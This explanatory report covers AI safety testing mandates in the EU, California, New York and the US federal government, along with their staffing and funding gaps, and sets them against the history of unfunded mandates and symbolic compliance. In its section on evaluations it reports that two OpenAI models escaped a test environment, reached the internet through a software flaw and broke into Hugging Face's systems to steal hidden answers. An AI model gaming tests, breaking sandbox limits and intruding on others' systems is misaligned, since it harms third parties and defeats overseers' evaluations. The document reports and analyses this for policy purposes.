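# What happens to AI safety evaluation mandates that lack funding and staff

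## The duties to test AI models for catastrophic risk, and the money and staff behind them

Governments in Europe and the United States now require, or ask, developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to test those models for danger. They have also given public bodies the job of checking that work and, in some cases, of testing the models themselves. A legal or official duty of either sort is an evaluation mandate. Enacting a mandate costs very little, but a public tester needs computing power, access to models that belong to somebody else, and specialists whom AI companies pay many times a civil servant's salary. A mandate without these may still produce documents, and the worry is that the documents will replace the testing. Judging how often that happens requires knowing what the duties are and what resources governments have committed to them, which vary greatly between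 governments as of December 2026.

### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A general-purpose model can write software, explain chemistry and draft a letter, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, California and New York instead classify a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

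Both states' laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the forms such an incident can take under New York's law. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

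The European Union uses the term systemic risk, which is broader than catastrophic risk. Commission guidance lists biological attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). A manipulation campaign could be serious while causing far fewer than 50 casualties.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Usually, the tester gives the model problems to solve in a closed computing environment, keeps the answers hidden, and treats the score as a measure of the capability. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, escaped the environment while OpenAI was running a test with hidden answers. According to The Next Web, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into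 the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. The score alone from such a test would be misleading.

Even ordinary evaluations take skilled people a good deal of time. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. Evaluators also have to experiment with the software around the model, because a weak set-up hides abilities that a better one would reveal. The results can trigger additional safeguards, as they did when evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could not rule out that the model might help novices produce biological weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

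### Who has to do what

The phrase "mandatory AI testing" is often used for three duties that fall on different parties and differ widely in cost. The first requires the developer to assess its own model and publish the findings at its own expense, which it can usually afford. The second requires a public body to check the developer's filing, which may mean only confirming that every section is filled in, or may mean finding out whether the contents are true. The third, and most expensive, requires a public body to run its own tests on the model. The main instruments combine these duties in different ways.

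| Instrument | Developers | Public body | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55, 91–93 and 101 | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risk | AI Office may demand documents, test models and require changes | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
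| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a registration and a share of the regulator's costs | New office in the Department of Financial Services monitors compliance and writes rules | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | May give the government early access to a model | National Security Agency sets and applies a secret threshold for cyber capability | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
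| US AI Action Plan | No duty | CAISSI, the federal AI testing centre, builds and runs evaluations | Recommendation to agencies |

Only the EU gives a single body legal powers both to check and to test, and even that body is not required to test.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the risks. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but did not change that date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

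The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so the national regulators who enforce the rest of the Act have no say over them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that increase in steps. Article 91 lets the Office demand technical documentation and model reports. If these prove insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists issues a formal alert, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require the provider to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make legally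 binding. Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The duties are binding, and the standard way to meet them is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, have signed it. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and fewer information requests than firms that did not sign, such as Meta.

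Two features of the law affect how much work falls to the Office. First, the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, so *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, describes the Hugging Face break-in as a murky area for enforcement. Second, the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. Three campaigning organisations made that point in an open letter to EU leaders and asked for public capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Without that capacity, the Office has to take the accuracy of the documents it obtains under Article 91 largely on trust.

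Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary reply of June 2026 that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That total includes lawyers, administrators and people whose work is to promote European AI.

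The safety unit deals with frontier models. In late July, The Next Web reported a staff of 36 for the unit responsible for evaluating them, which is almost certainly the same unit. A few departures, or a different way of counting contract staff, would explain the gap. The latest count is about 40, a New York Times figure from 27 September relayed by Uuk. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 staff in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Another 60 independent experts on the scientific panel advise the Office but do not work in it.

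The EU AI Office has grown slowly. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later it had just over 125, according to the European Commission's own page and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Transformer article attributes this to low pay, slow procedures and a rule that staff must hold EU citizenship. Salaries in recent job postings ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures.

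The Office is due to get more posts, though accounts differ on when. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 people, partly to run a testing scheme for companies and to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story from the eve of enforcement, reports that the Office is adding 38 people. Politis reports about 40 new posts across the safety and compliance units during 2027, probably the same posts as the 38. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027.

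Pour Demain, a think tank that signed the open letter, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, Christoph reports. Critics cite this target most often, and the fair comparison is with the 71 staff in the two units, some of whom work on other parts of the Act, rather than the 140 in the whole Office. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for at least 200 in those two units. Both figures are judgments by people who want stronger enforcement, and neither has a public costing as detailed as the one for the American centre. But the Office does have well over 100 separate responsibilities, by Transformer's count, and a starting budget of €46.5 million to meet them.

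The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A unit of 40 people could read the replies, but repeating the tests behind them for every major developer and every category of systemic risk would be much more work.

### California and New York

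California's law, SB 53, places many duties on developers and very few on the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* (2025) describes the developers' duties. A "large frontier developer", meaning one with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigates risk and protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and any role outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if lives are at imminent risk. The law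 forbids materially false or misleading statements about any of this, and penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

Because of the words "if any", California requires developers only to disclose whether an outside evaluator took part, not to hire one. The law treats developers as compliant if they already put the required information in the "system cards" they release with their models, which suggests that the legislature wanted to write existing practice into law more than to raise standards.

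Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and may share them with other authorities. The law does not task it with testing models, and checking whether an assessment is true would require expertise that an emergency agency doesn't otherwise need. SB 53 also creates a public computing cluster, CalCompute, at the University of California, but it is meant for startups and researchers.

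Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to monitor compliance, and the office can write rules.

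That gives New York a clearer duty to check than California has, though still no duty to test. Large developers must also help fund New York's office by paying a proportional share of its operating expenses, but this requirement doesn't set the total. Davis Wright Tremaine's detailed accounts of the two laws mention no budget or headcount for either state's office. Both laws are also threatened by a presidential order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome.

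### The US federal government

Federal law does not require developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risk or to submit them for testing. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, comes closest to such a requirement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework around it. A participating developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, the section containing these provisions does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

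The benchmark covers only cyber capability, not biological weapons or loss of control, which both state definitions include. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and so both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no qualified outsider can catch an error.

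The agencies must carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations". The phrase is standard in executive orders, but it accurately describes the funding here. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, that the Treasury had requested no money specifically for the vulnerability clearinghouse it must now form, and that the resources for the benchmarking process remain unclear. The duties have deadlines, and each agency must staff the work from its existing resources.

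The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has the most experience of this work but plays almost no part in Order 14409. The order has the lead agencies consult the director of CAISSI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but does not name CAISSI. CAISSI started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took its present name in 2026. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

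CAISI's own tasks come mostly from the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. Under the plan, the centre should bring AI expertise into government, develop evaluations, keep testing new American and foreign models, and share the findings. The Institute for Progress acknowledges in a footnote that these tasks are a "should" and not a "shall". A court could not force the centre to carry them out, and developers do not have to cooperate.

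In the autumn of 2026, the White House added another voluntary agreement, an Accord on Super Intelligence with six developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was also planning in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Their departure would be a noticeable loss for such a small centre.

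### What the American centre has, and what its work would cost

CAISI gets $10 million a year and had no permanent leader as of November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Institute for Progress puts the centre's 2026 funding at $15 million because it counts a loan as well as the up to $10 million that Congress appropriated for the fiscal year. The $10 million loan, from a federal fund for upgrading government technology called the Technology Modernization Fund, was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million a year. It predates the Action Plan and had a narrower purpose, but the institute included it because the work overlaps. The loan period ended with fiscal 2026 in September, so $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can count on.

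To estimate what the centre needs, the institute took its tasks from the Action Plan and from the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the 2025 renaming, sorted them into four streams of work, and asked how many people each would take. It interviewed members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. It priced each post at about $350,000 a year, which is a top-of-scale federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. The streams came out as follows:

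- developing evaluations and standards, $24.6 million;
- monitoring the field and running evaluations, $13.7 million;
- sharing findings and working with industry and international bodies, $10.2 million;
- bringing frontier expertise into government, $3.5 million.

That comes to $52 million, or roughly 150 people at the institute's cost of $350,000 per person. Leadership, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. A minimal version that could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards but do little else would cost $26 million. The current $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing.

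These estimates come from the Institute for Progress, which openly advocates more funding from Congress for the centre. Charging every post at the same high rate overstates the cost of administrators, as the institute admits, and understates that of senior researchers. Computing comes to only 8 percent of the staff-and-overhead bill, which looks low for a body that is supposed to test models continuously. Still, errors of this size would not close the funding gap, because even half the minimal estimate exceeds the centre's appropriation.

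The White House, which had no obvious wish to inflate the figure, requested $27 million in the president's budget for fiscal 2027, almost exactly the cost of the institute's minimal centre. It prepared the request before the spring's jump in AI hacking ability (Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5). The Federation of American Scientists' estimate of $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up, is harder to compare because it covers a bigger institution with a high-security computing facility and an emergency role advising the president. That estimate too comes from a proposal for expansion.

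Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million and has a much larger budget than CAISSI. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that the British institute receives about $80 million a year. That is close to the Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate for a fully equipped American centre, but the two figures are not independent, because the estimate used the British institute as one of its benchmarks. In August 2025 the British institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay above ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts.

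Britain's institute was the best-staffed public tester of frontier models, but when Transformer compared it with the EU's AI Office in 2025, it had no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce. The AI Office can fine a developer billions of euros, but the unit that would have to establish the facts has only about 40 people.

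## What an unfunded mandate is and why legislatures pass them

An unfunded mandate is a duty that a government imposes without providing the money, staff, expertise or access needed to carry it out. People use the phrase for three situations, and most of the American literature concerns the two that matter less for AI testing.

"Unfunded mandate" originally described one government giving orders to another without paying for them. For example, the federal government sets a stricter standard for sewage treatment, and cities have to find the money to meet it. Business groups then borrowed the phrase for the costs that regulation puts on private firms. In a third sense, a government gives a task to one of its own agencies and doesn't pay for it. CAISSI's budget gap is an example of this third kind, the only one that leaves the agency doing the checking short of money.

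Legislatures often put the cost on firms deliberately. California's SB 53 makes large developers pay for their own risk assessments because they create the risk, own the model and can afford the work. If the state reimbursed them, taxpayers would subsidise the companies' safety work. SB 53 is therefore an unfunded mandate on industry, but whether the state can check what the companies file is a separate question. The law professor Adler thinks the term "unfunded mandate" is too imprecise to be of much use, and defends even the duties that the federal government puts on states as legitimate choices about which level of government should decide and pay.

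### Why the money does not follow the duty

In the US Congress, the committees that draft bills creating a duty are separate from those that draft bills funding it. The authorising committee's bill often includes an authorisation of appropriations, a clause permitting Congress to spend money on the duty, but an agency can spend only after Congress passes an appropriation. The appropriations committees draft those bills every year, and the duty must compete with all other programmes for the same funds. A member can therefore vote to create a duty and vote against funding it the following year.

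Legislators also get credit for a mandate as soon as it passes. Senator John Glenn, summarising the objections of state and local officials at a hearing in January 1995, said that unfunded mandates let Congress "get credit for passing some worthy mandate or program" and leave others to cut services or raise taxes. The mandate fails gradually and years later, as deadlines slip and inspections don't happen, and by then voters are more likely to blame the agency than the legislators. Failure is especially easy to miss when the mandate requires testing, because outsiders can't easily tell a test that nobody ran from one that found nothing.

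Visible problems make the temptation stronger. Antonelli, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes a federal advisory body as saying that Washington tends to treat any "emotional, hot, and highly visible" problem as a national issue, and often legislates without considering whether anyone can comply.

Cynicism doesn't explain every unfunded mandate. Ed Koch voted for many federal mandates as a congressman, confident that they were sensible solutions, and attacked "the mandate millstone" in 1980 after he became mayor of New York and had to carry them out. Senator Dirk Kempthorne, the main Republican sponsor of the 1995 reform, blamed the federal deficit. He said Congress had once sent grants along with its demands and kept making the demands after the money ran out. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021) records both men's arguments. The remedy depends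 on why legislators pass these mandates. A cost estimate should help if they don't know what a duty will cost, but if they know and want the credit anyway, only a rule that ties the duty to the money will make much difference.

### From the 1984 report to the 1995 Act

Antonelli quotes the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a federal body that studied how national, state and local governments dealt with each other. The foreword to its *Regulatory Federalism* (1984) described states and localities as "conscripted" into national battles over pollution, discrimination and safety. The commission did not count the conditions attached to a federal grant as mandates, because a state could legally refuse the grant. It reversed that position in 1994, arguing that federal grants had become so large a part of state budgets that refusing them was no longer realistic.

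On 27 October 1993, as part of a campaign by states and cities against unfunded mandates, local officials across the country held press conferences and released a survey estimating that federal mandates cost cities alone $6.5 billion a year. The estimate was weak because the cities that took part were not a random sample and nobody independently checked their numbers. The campaign succeeded anyway. Newspapers ran 22 articles on unfunded mandates in 1992 and 836 in 1994, and in March 1995 Congress passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act by 91 votes to 9 in the Senate and 394 to 28 in the House.

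The campaign probably also explains why the Act leaves out federal agencies. Governors and mayors have their own voters and can embarrass Congress, but the head of a small federal agency works for the president and can hardly campaign against the president's budget. The Act covers "enforceable duties" on state, local and tribal governments and on the private sector. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO Explains Its Principles for Identifying Mandates in Legislation* defines a mandate as generally something required of a "nonfederal entity". A law that gave CAISSI no new money but ordered it to test every frontier model would therefore not count as a mandate on CAISSI. The Budget Office would still estimate the effect on the federal budget, but the Act's procedures would not apply to the shortfall.

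Under those procedures, when a committee sends a bill to the floor, the Budget Office must first estimate whether the bill's mandates would cost other governments more than $50 million, or the private sector more than $100 million, in any of the first five years. The thresholds rise with inflation, and the Congressional Budget Office (2025) put them at $103 million and $206 million for that year.

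If a bill would impose unfunded costs above the threshold on other governments, any member can raise a point of order, a formal objection to considering the bill. The House then decides by majority vote whether to go ahead. The Senate can also waive the objection, and has switched several times between requiring a simple majority and three-fifths of its members to do so, most recently returning to a simple majority in 2021. Costs to private firms need an estimate, but members can't raise a point of order just because those costs are high. Here too, Congress treated costs to business as more acceptable than costs to governments.

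The Act does not apply to provisions on constitutional rights, discrimination, emergency aid, the auditing of grants, national security, treaties and parts of Social Security, or to most conditions of federal aid. *Unfunded Mandates* (2004), a report by the congressional audit office now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that a provision can also escape the Act if lawmakers add it to a bill after the Budget Office's first review.

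One clause, proposed by Senator Robert Byrd and adopted by the Senate 100–0, deals directly with the split between authorising and appropriating. If a bill relies on future appropriations to pay for a mandate on other governments, it must also provide for what happens if the money falls short. The responsible agency must notify Congress within 30 days of the start of the fiscal year and recommend either a cheaper version of the duty or its suspension for the year. The mandate then has no effect until Congress acts. This is the only part of the Act based on actual funding rather than estimates. A similar clause in a testing mandate would stop an agency from formally holding a duty it could not perform, though it would not get any models tested.

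### What the Act changed

Members rarely win these objections. Between 1996 and 2020 they raised 63 points of order in the House and four in the Senate, and only three succeeded. All three blocked increases in the minimum wage, which Congress raised anyway in 1996 and 2007. From 2009 to 2016, House members often used the procedure's ten minutes of debate to complain about matters such as the pace of business or limits on amendments.

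State and local officials still think the Act works as a deterrent. Raymond Scheppach, who ran the National Governors Association, testified in 2001 that direct mandates had "declined sharply" and that sponsors now asked in advance whether a bill would cause trouble under the Act. The Congressional Research Service confirms that some sponsors rewrote bills to keep the cost below the threshold. From 1996 to 2019, Congress enacted only 16 laws containing mandates on other governments that the Budget Office expected to exceed the threshold.

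That small number is hard to interpret, because Congress may have dropped expensive ideas or may have pursued them in forms that the Act doesn't count. Of the 457 mandates it imposed on other governments between 2006 and 2019, 424 fell below the threshold. In the same period, it imposed 129 mandates on private firms that exceeded the higher private-sector threshold. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which lobbies for the states and has an incentive to estimate high, claimed in 2008 that Congress had shifted at least $131 billion in costs to the states in five years while passing fewer than a dozen mandates above the threshold.

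GAO concluded in testimony that the Act generates information about mandates but does not preclude them. GAO consulted 52 people and organisations for *Unfunded Mandates* (2005), and they commented on the Act's coverage far more than on any other issue. Business and state officials mostly wanted broader coverage. Environmental and social groups defended the exclusions, and one participant warned that raising more red flags would make each one less meaningful. This evidence suggests that cost estimates have some influence on how legislators write bills but do not make Congress fund the mandates.

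The Act also contained an evaluation mandate, which gave the Advisory Commission 18 months to review existing mandates on states and cities. In its January 1996 draft, the commission recommended ending several that had strong support in Congress. Its members then voted along party lines not to release a final report, and the commission lost its funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, most observers thought the draft had contributed to the loss of funding. This suggests that a small public evaluator can lose its budget for doing the work it was assigned.

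### Special education without the promised money

Two large school programmes test the definition, because both work through conditions attached to federal grants and so fall outside the 1995 Act.

In 1975 Congress required states that took federal special education money to give every child with a disability a suitable education at public expense, and promised to cover part of the extra cost. The federal contribution was due to rise from 5 percent of the nation's average spending per pupil to 40 percent by 1982 (Education Week, 2023). *How Schools Make Up for the Feds’ Unfulfilled Special Ed. Funding Commitment* (Peetz Stephens, 2025) reports that the government has never paid that much and has exceeded 20 percent only once, in 2009. The law now only authorises the 40 percent, so Congress can appropriate far less without breaking it.

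According to the U.S. Department of Education, the federal share was 8 percent in 1995, 18 percent in 2004 and about 10 percent in 2025. One-off stimulus money nearly doubled the federal contribution in 2009. Lately the appropriation has stayed almost flat at $14.2 billion while the number of children has grown. In 2025 it came to $1,786 for each of 7.9 million children. The full 40 percent would have cost nearly $7,000 a child, or about $55 billion.

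Schools still provide the services. The number of children served rose from 5.5 million in 1995 to about 8 million, while the federal share rose in some years and fell in others. A state that takes the grant must serve every child who qualifies, even if the grant doesn't cover them all, and both states and school districts must generally keep up their own spending from year to year. Under the Act, parents can also take a school to a hearing and then to court. A failure to provide services soon affects a particular child, whose family has a strong interest in getting them.

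The law has not secured good results for these children. In 2024 only 28 percent of fourth-graders with disabilities read at or above the "Basic" level on the national test, down from 33 percent in 2015 and short of the 40 percent target. Enforcement can also produce a lot of paperwork along with the service, and many of these children's teachers spend a lot of time on forms. The department cites a report from one state in which nearly 70 percent of special education teachers spent more than a fifth of their day on paperwork. It chose that example while arguing for looser paperwork rules, but Congress had already acknowledged the problem in 2004.

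When the federal government paid 10 percent instead of 40, states and school districts covered the difference from their own taxes. A federal testing centre cannot raise taxes, so although special education is an encouraging precedent for enforcement, it offers little guidance on how the centre would cover a shortfall.

### No Child Left Behind and the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required states to test their pupils and bring all of them to "proficient" in reading and mathematics by 2014. It left each state to design its own tests and decide what counted as proficient (National Center for Education Statistics, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, 2011). Schools that fell behind faced penalties. According to *How Can a Student Be 'Proficient' in One State But Not Another?* (Abamu, 2018), some states significantly lowered their proficiency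 standards to avoid a failing label or the loss of federal money.

Federal statisticians could check this because a separate national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), did not change when the state tests did. For each state they worked out the NAEP score equivalent to its pass mark, which put all the pass marks on one scale. Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, compared the results for 2005 and 2007. Among states that had substantially changed their tests in between, the statistically significant movements were as follows:

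| Grade and subject | States that changed their test | Standard fell | Standard rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Grade 8 reading | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Grade 4 mathematics | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 18 | 9 | 3 |

In total, standards fell in 26 cases and rose in 12. Education Week (2009) corrected an early version of its story, which wrongly said that a majority of states had weakened their standards. Most standards did not change significantly in states that kept the same tests. The study cannot show why a state changed its test, and because it starts in 2005, it misses any state that set an easy standard at the outset.

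Many states set low standards. In 2007, 31 states counted fourth-graders as proficient in reading at a level below NAEP's "Basic", which means only partial mastery. About 70 percent of the variation between states in the share of pupils passing came from differences in how hard the standards were.

Whether the law was an unfunded mandate is disputed. States and school districts complained that federal grants did not cover their costs. The federal government owed them nothing more under the reasoning of the 1995 Act, since a state could avoid the testing by turning down the grants. But no state could realistically afford to turn them down, by the Advisory Commission's reasoning of 1994. The size of any shortfall depends on which costs are counted, because running a test costs far less than teaching every child well enough to pass it.

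The mapping study also cannot show how much the money mattered. Lowering the standard cost little, and a state could do it because it couldn't afford to raise achievement or because it simply wanted better figures. A lack of money does not by itself determine what happens to a duty. Special education had a large, well-documented funding shortfall, but schools delivered the services because they had other funds and parents could insist. Under No Child Left Behind, larger grants would have made real improvement easier, but states could still have lowered their own standards. SB 53 leaves a similar power with AI developers, who set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the developers it covers most fully are not short of money.

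## What symbolic compliance is, and what it is not

In symbolic compliance, an organisation produces the visible part of a duty, such as a document, a procedure or an office, without the activity that lawmakers wanted from it. This can go further than lowering pass marks, as some states did under No Child Left Behind, because those states still tested their pupils and published the scores. Sociologists have studied symbolic compliance since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and personnel departments, and by their account it doesn't require anyone to lie.

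### Structures kept for appearance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many of an organisation's departments and procedures exist because laws, professions and public opinion expect them, rather than because they help coordinate its work, which is the usual explanation. An organisation with the expected parts looks responsible, so it attracts money and support and is more likely to survive, whether or not the parts do anything useful. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations "myths" because people accept them without checking their effects.

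The expected structure often fits the daily work badly. A government-required curriculum may not suit a school's pupils, and a school that monitored itself closely would create a public record of the mismatch. Organisations avoid creating such a record by decoupling, which means separating their formal policy from what they do. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't inspect it too closely. Goals become vague and data on results become hard to see, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith.

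Inspection threatens this arrangement because an inspector might find problems. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organisations to minimise inspection and make what remained ceremonial. They also expected outsiders to accept this, since a government agency or accrediting body finds it easier to take credentials at face value than to check the work behind them. A regulator with too few staff has another reason to take them at face value.

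Their paper presents a theory with illustrations, and they expected it to fit some organisations better than others. Decoupling should be rare where customers can easily judge the product and common where they can't. A risk assessment of a frontier model is close to the second case, because it produces a judgment that a catastrophe is unlikely, and nobody can confirm that by using the model for a few months.

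The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews applied the idea to governments in *Looking Like a State* (2013). They borrowed the term "mimicry" from biology, where a harmless snake may be protected by having the colours of a venomous one. A government can pass a model procurement law or open an anti-corruption commission, and collect the aid money attached to it, while officials carry on as before. They also warned against "premature load bearing", which means giving a new institution more work than it can yet handle. The strain can destroy what capacity it has. An unfunded testing mandate carries both risks, since it creates an office that looks like a working tester and then overloads it.

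### Vague laws and trusting judges

Employment law provides the best numbers on what happens when officials accept appearances. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination at work without clearly defining it. The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman argued in 1992 that firms are most likely to respond with symbolic structures when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures, and has weak enforcement, according to a podcast episode on this research, Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024). Employers set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and other firms copied the ones that survived legal challenges. (The political scientist Richard Matland uses a similar term, "symbolic implementation", for policies whose goals are both vague and disputed.)

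Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges did this increasingly often. Judges did it most when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intent. An official reading a developer's safety report is in much the same position, because the official can't observe the danger directly.

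*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up study of 989 judicial opinions, looked at how much this affected who won. It separated the structures judges had examined from those they had relied on without examining whether they worked. Even minimal scrutiny counted as examination, so the study probably understates how often judges took structures on trust.

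By the study's estimates, each structure that a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of even a partial win by about two-thirds, and each one that the judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 percent. Unexamined structures therefore helped employers in court nearly as much as those that judges had examined and approved. Judges accepted almost twice as many structures without examination as they examined and approved. In the district courts, the share of opinions with at least one such structure rose from 20–30 percent in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35 percent by 1999.

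Judges might have decided for the employer first and mentioned the grievance procedure afterwards, and written opinions can't rule this out. But the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked judges to end a case before trial, a stage at which the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour. Krieger and colleagues think liberal judges may be more impressed by the trappings of due process. If so, appointing reviewers who care about the law's purpose would not be enough to protect that purpose.

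In 1998 the US Supreme Court accepted grievance procedures as part of a defence in some harassment cases. Dobbin's *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book on the subject, says that what sustains symbolic measures is "not evidence that they work, but evidence that they work in court". American law also rewards internal compliance programmes in many other fields, such as environmental protection, securities and health care. However, Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct.

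The employers had in effect written the standard that judges later applied to them. AI developers did much the same in California when SB 53 accepted their existing system cards. Those cards contain real test results, so they have much more substance than a notice posted at work.

Power's *The Audit Society* makes a broader claim about auditing, which expanded rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. The book argues that much of it had become a ritual, in which auditors examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. In Power's account, the organisation learns to keep records that an auditor can check, and the public takes comfort from the certificate. Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* disputes the thesis but acknowledges its extraordinary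 success. The court studies are better evidence because they count specific decisions, whereas a claim about a whole society is hard to test.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Organisations can also carry out a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls this means–ends decoupling and distinguishes it from policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't do what its policy requires.

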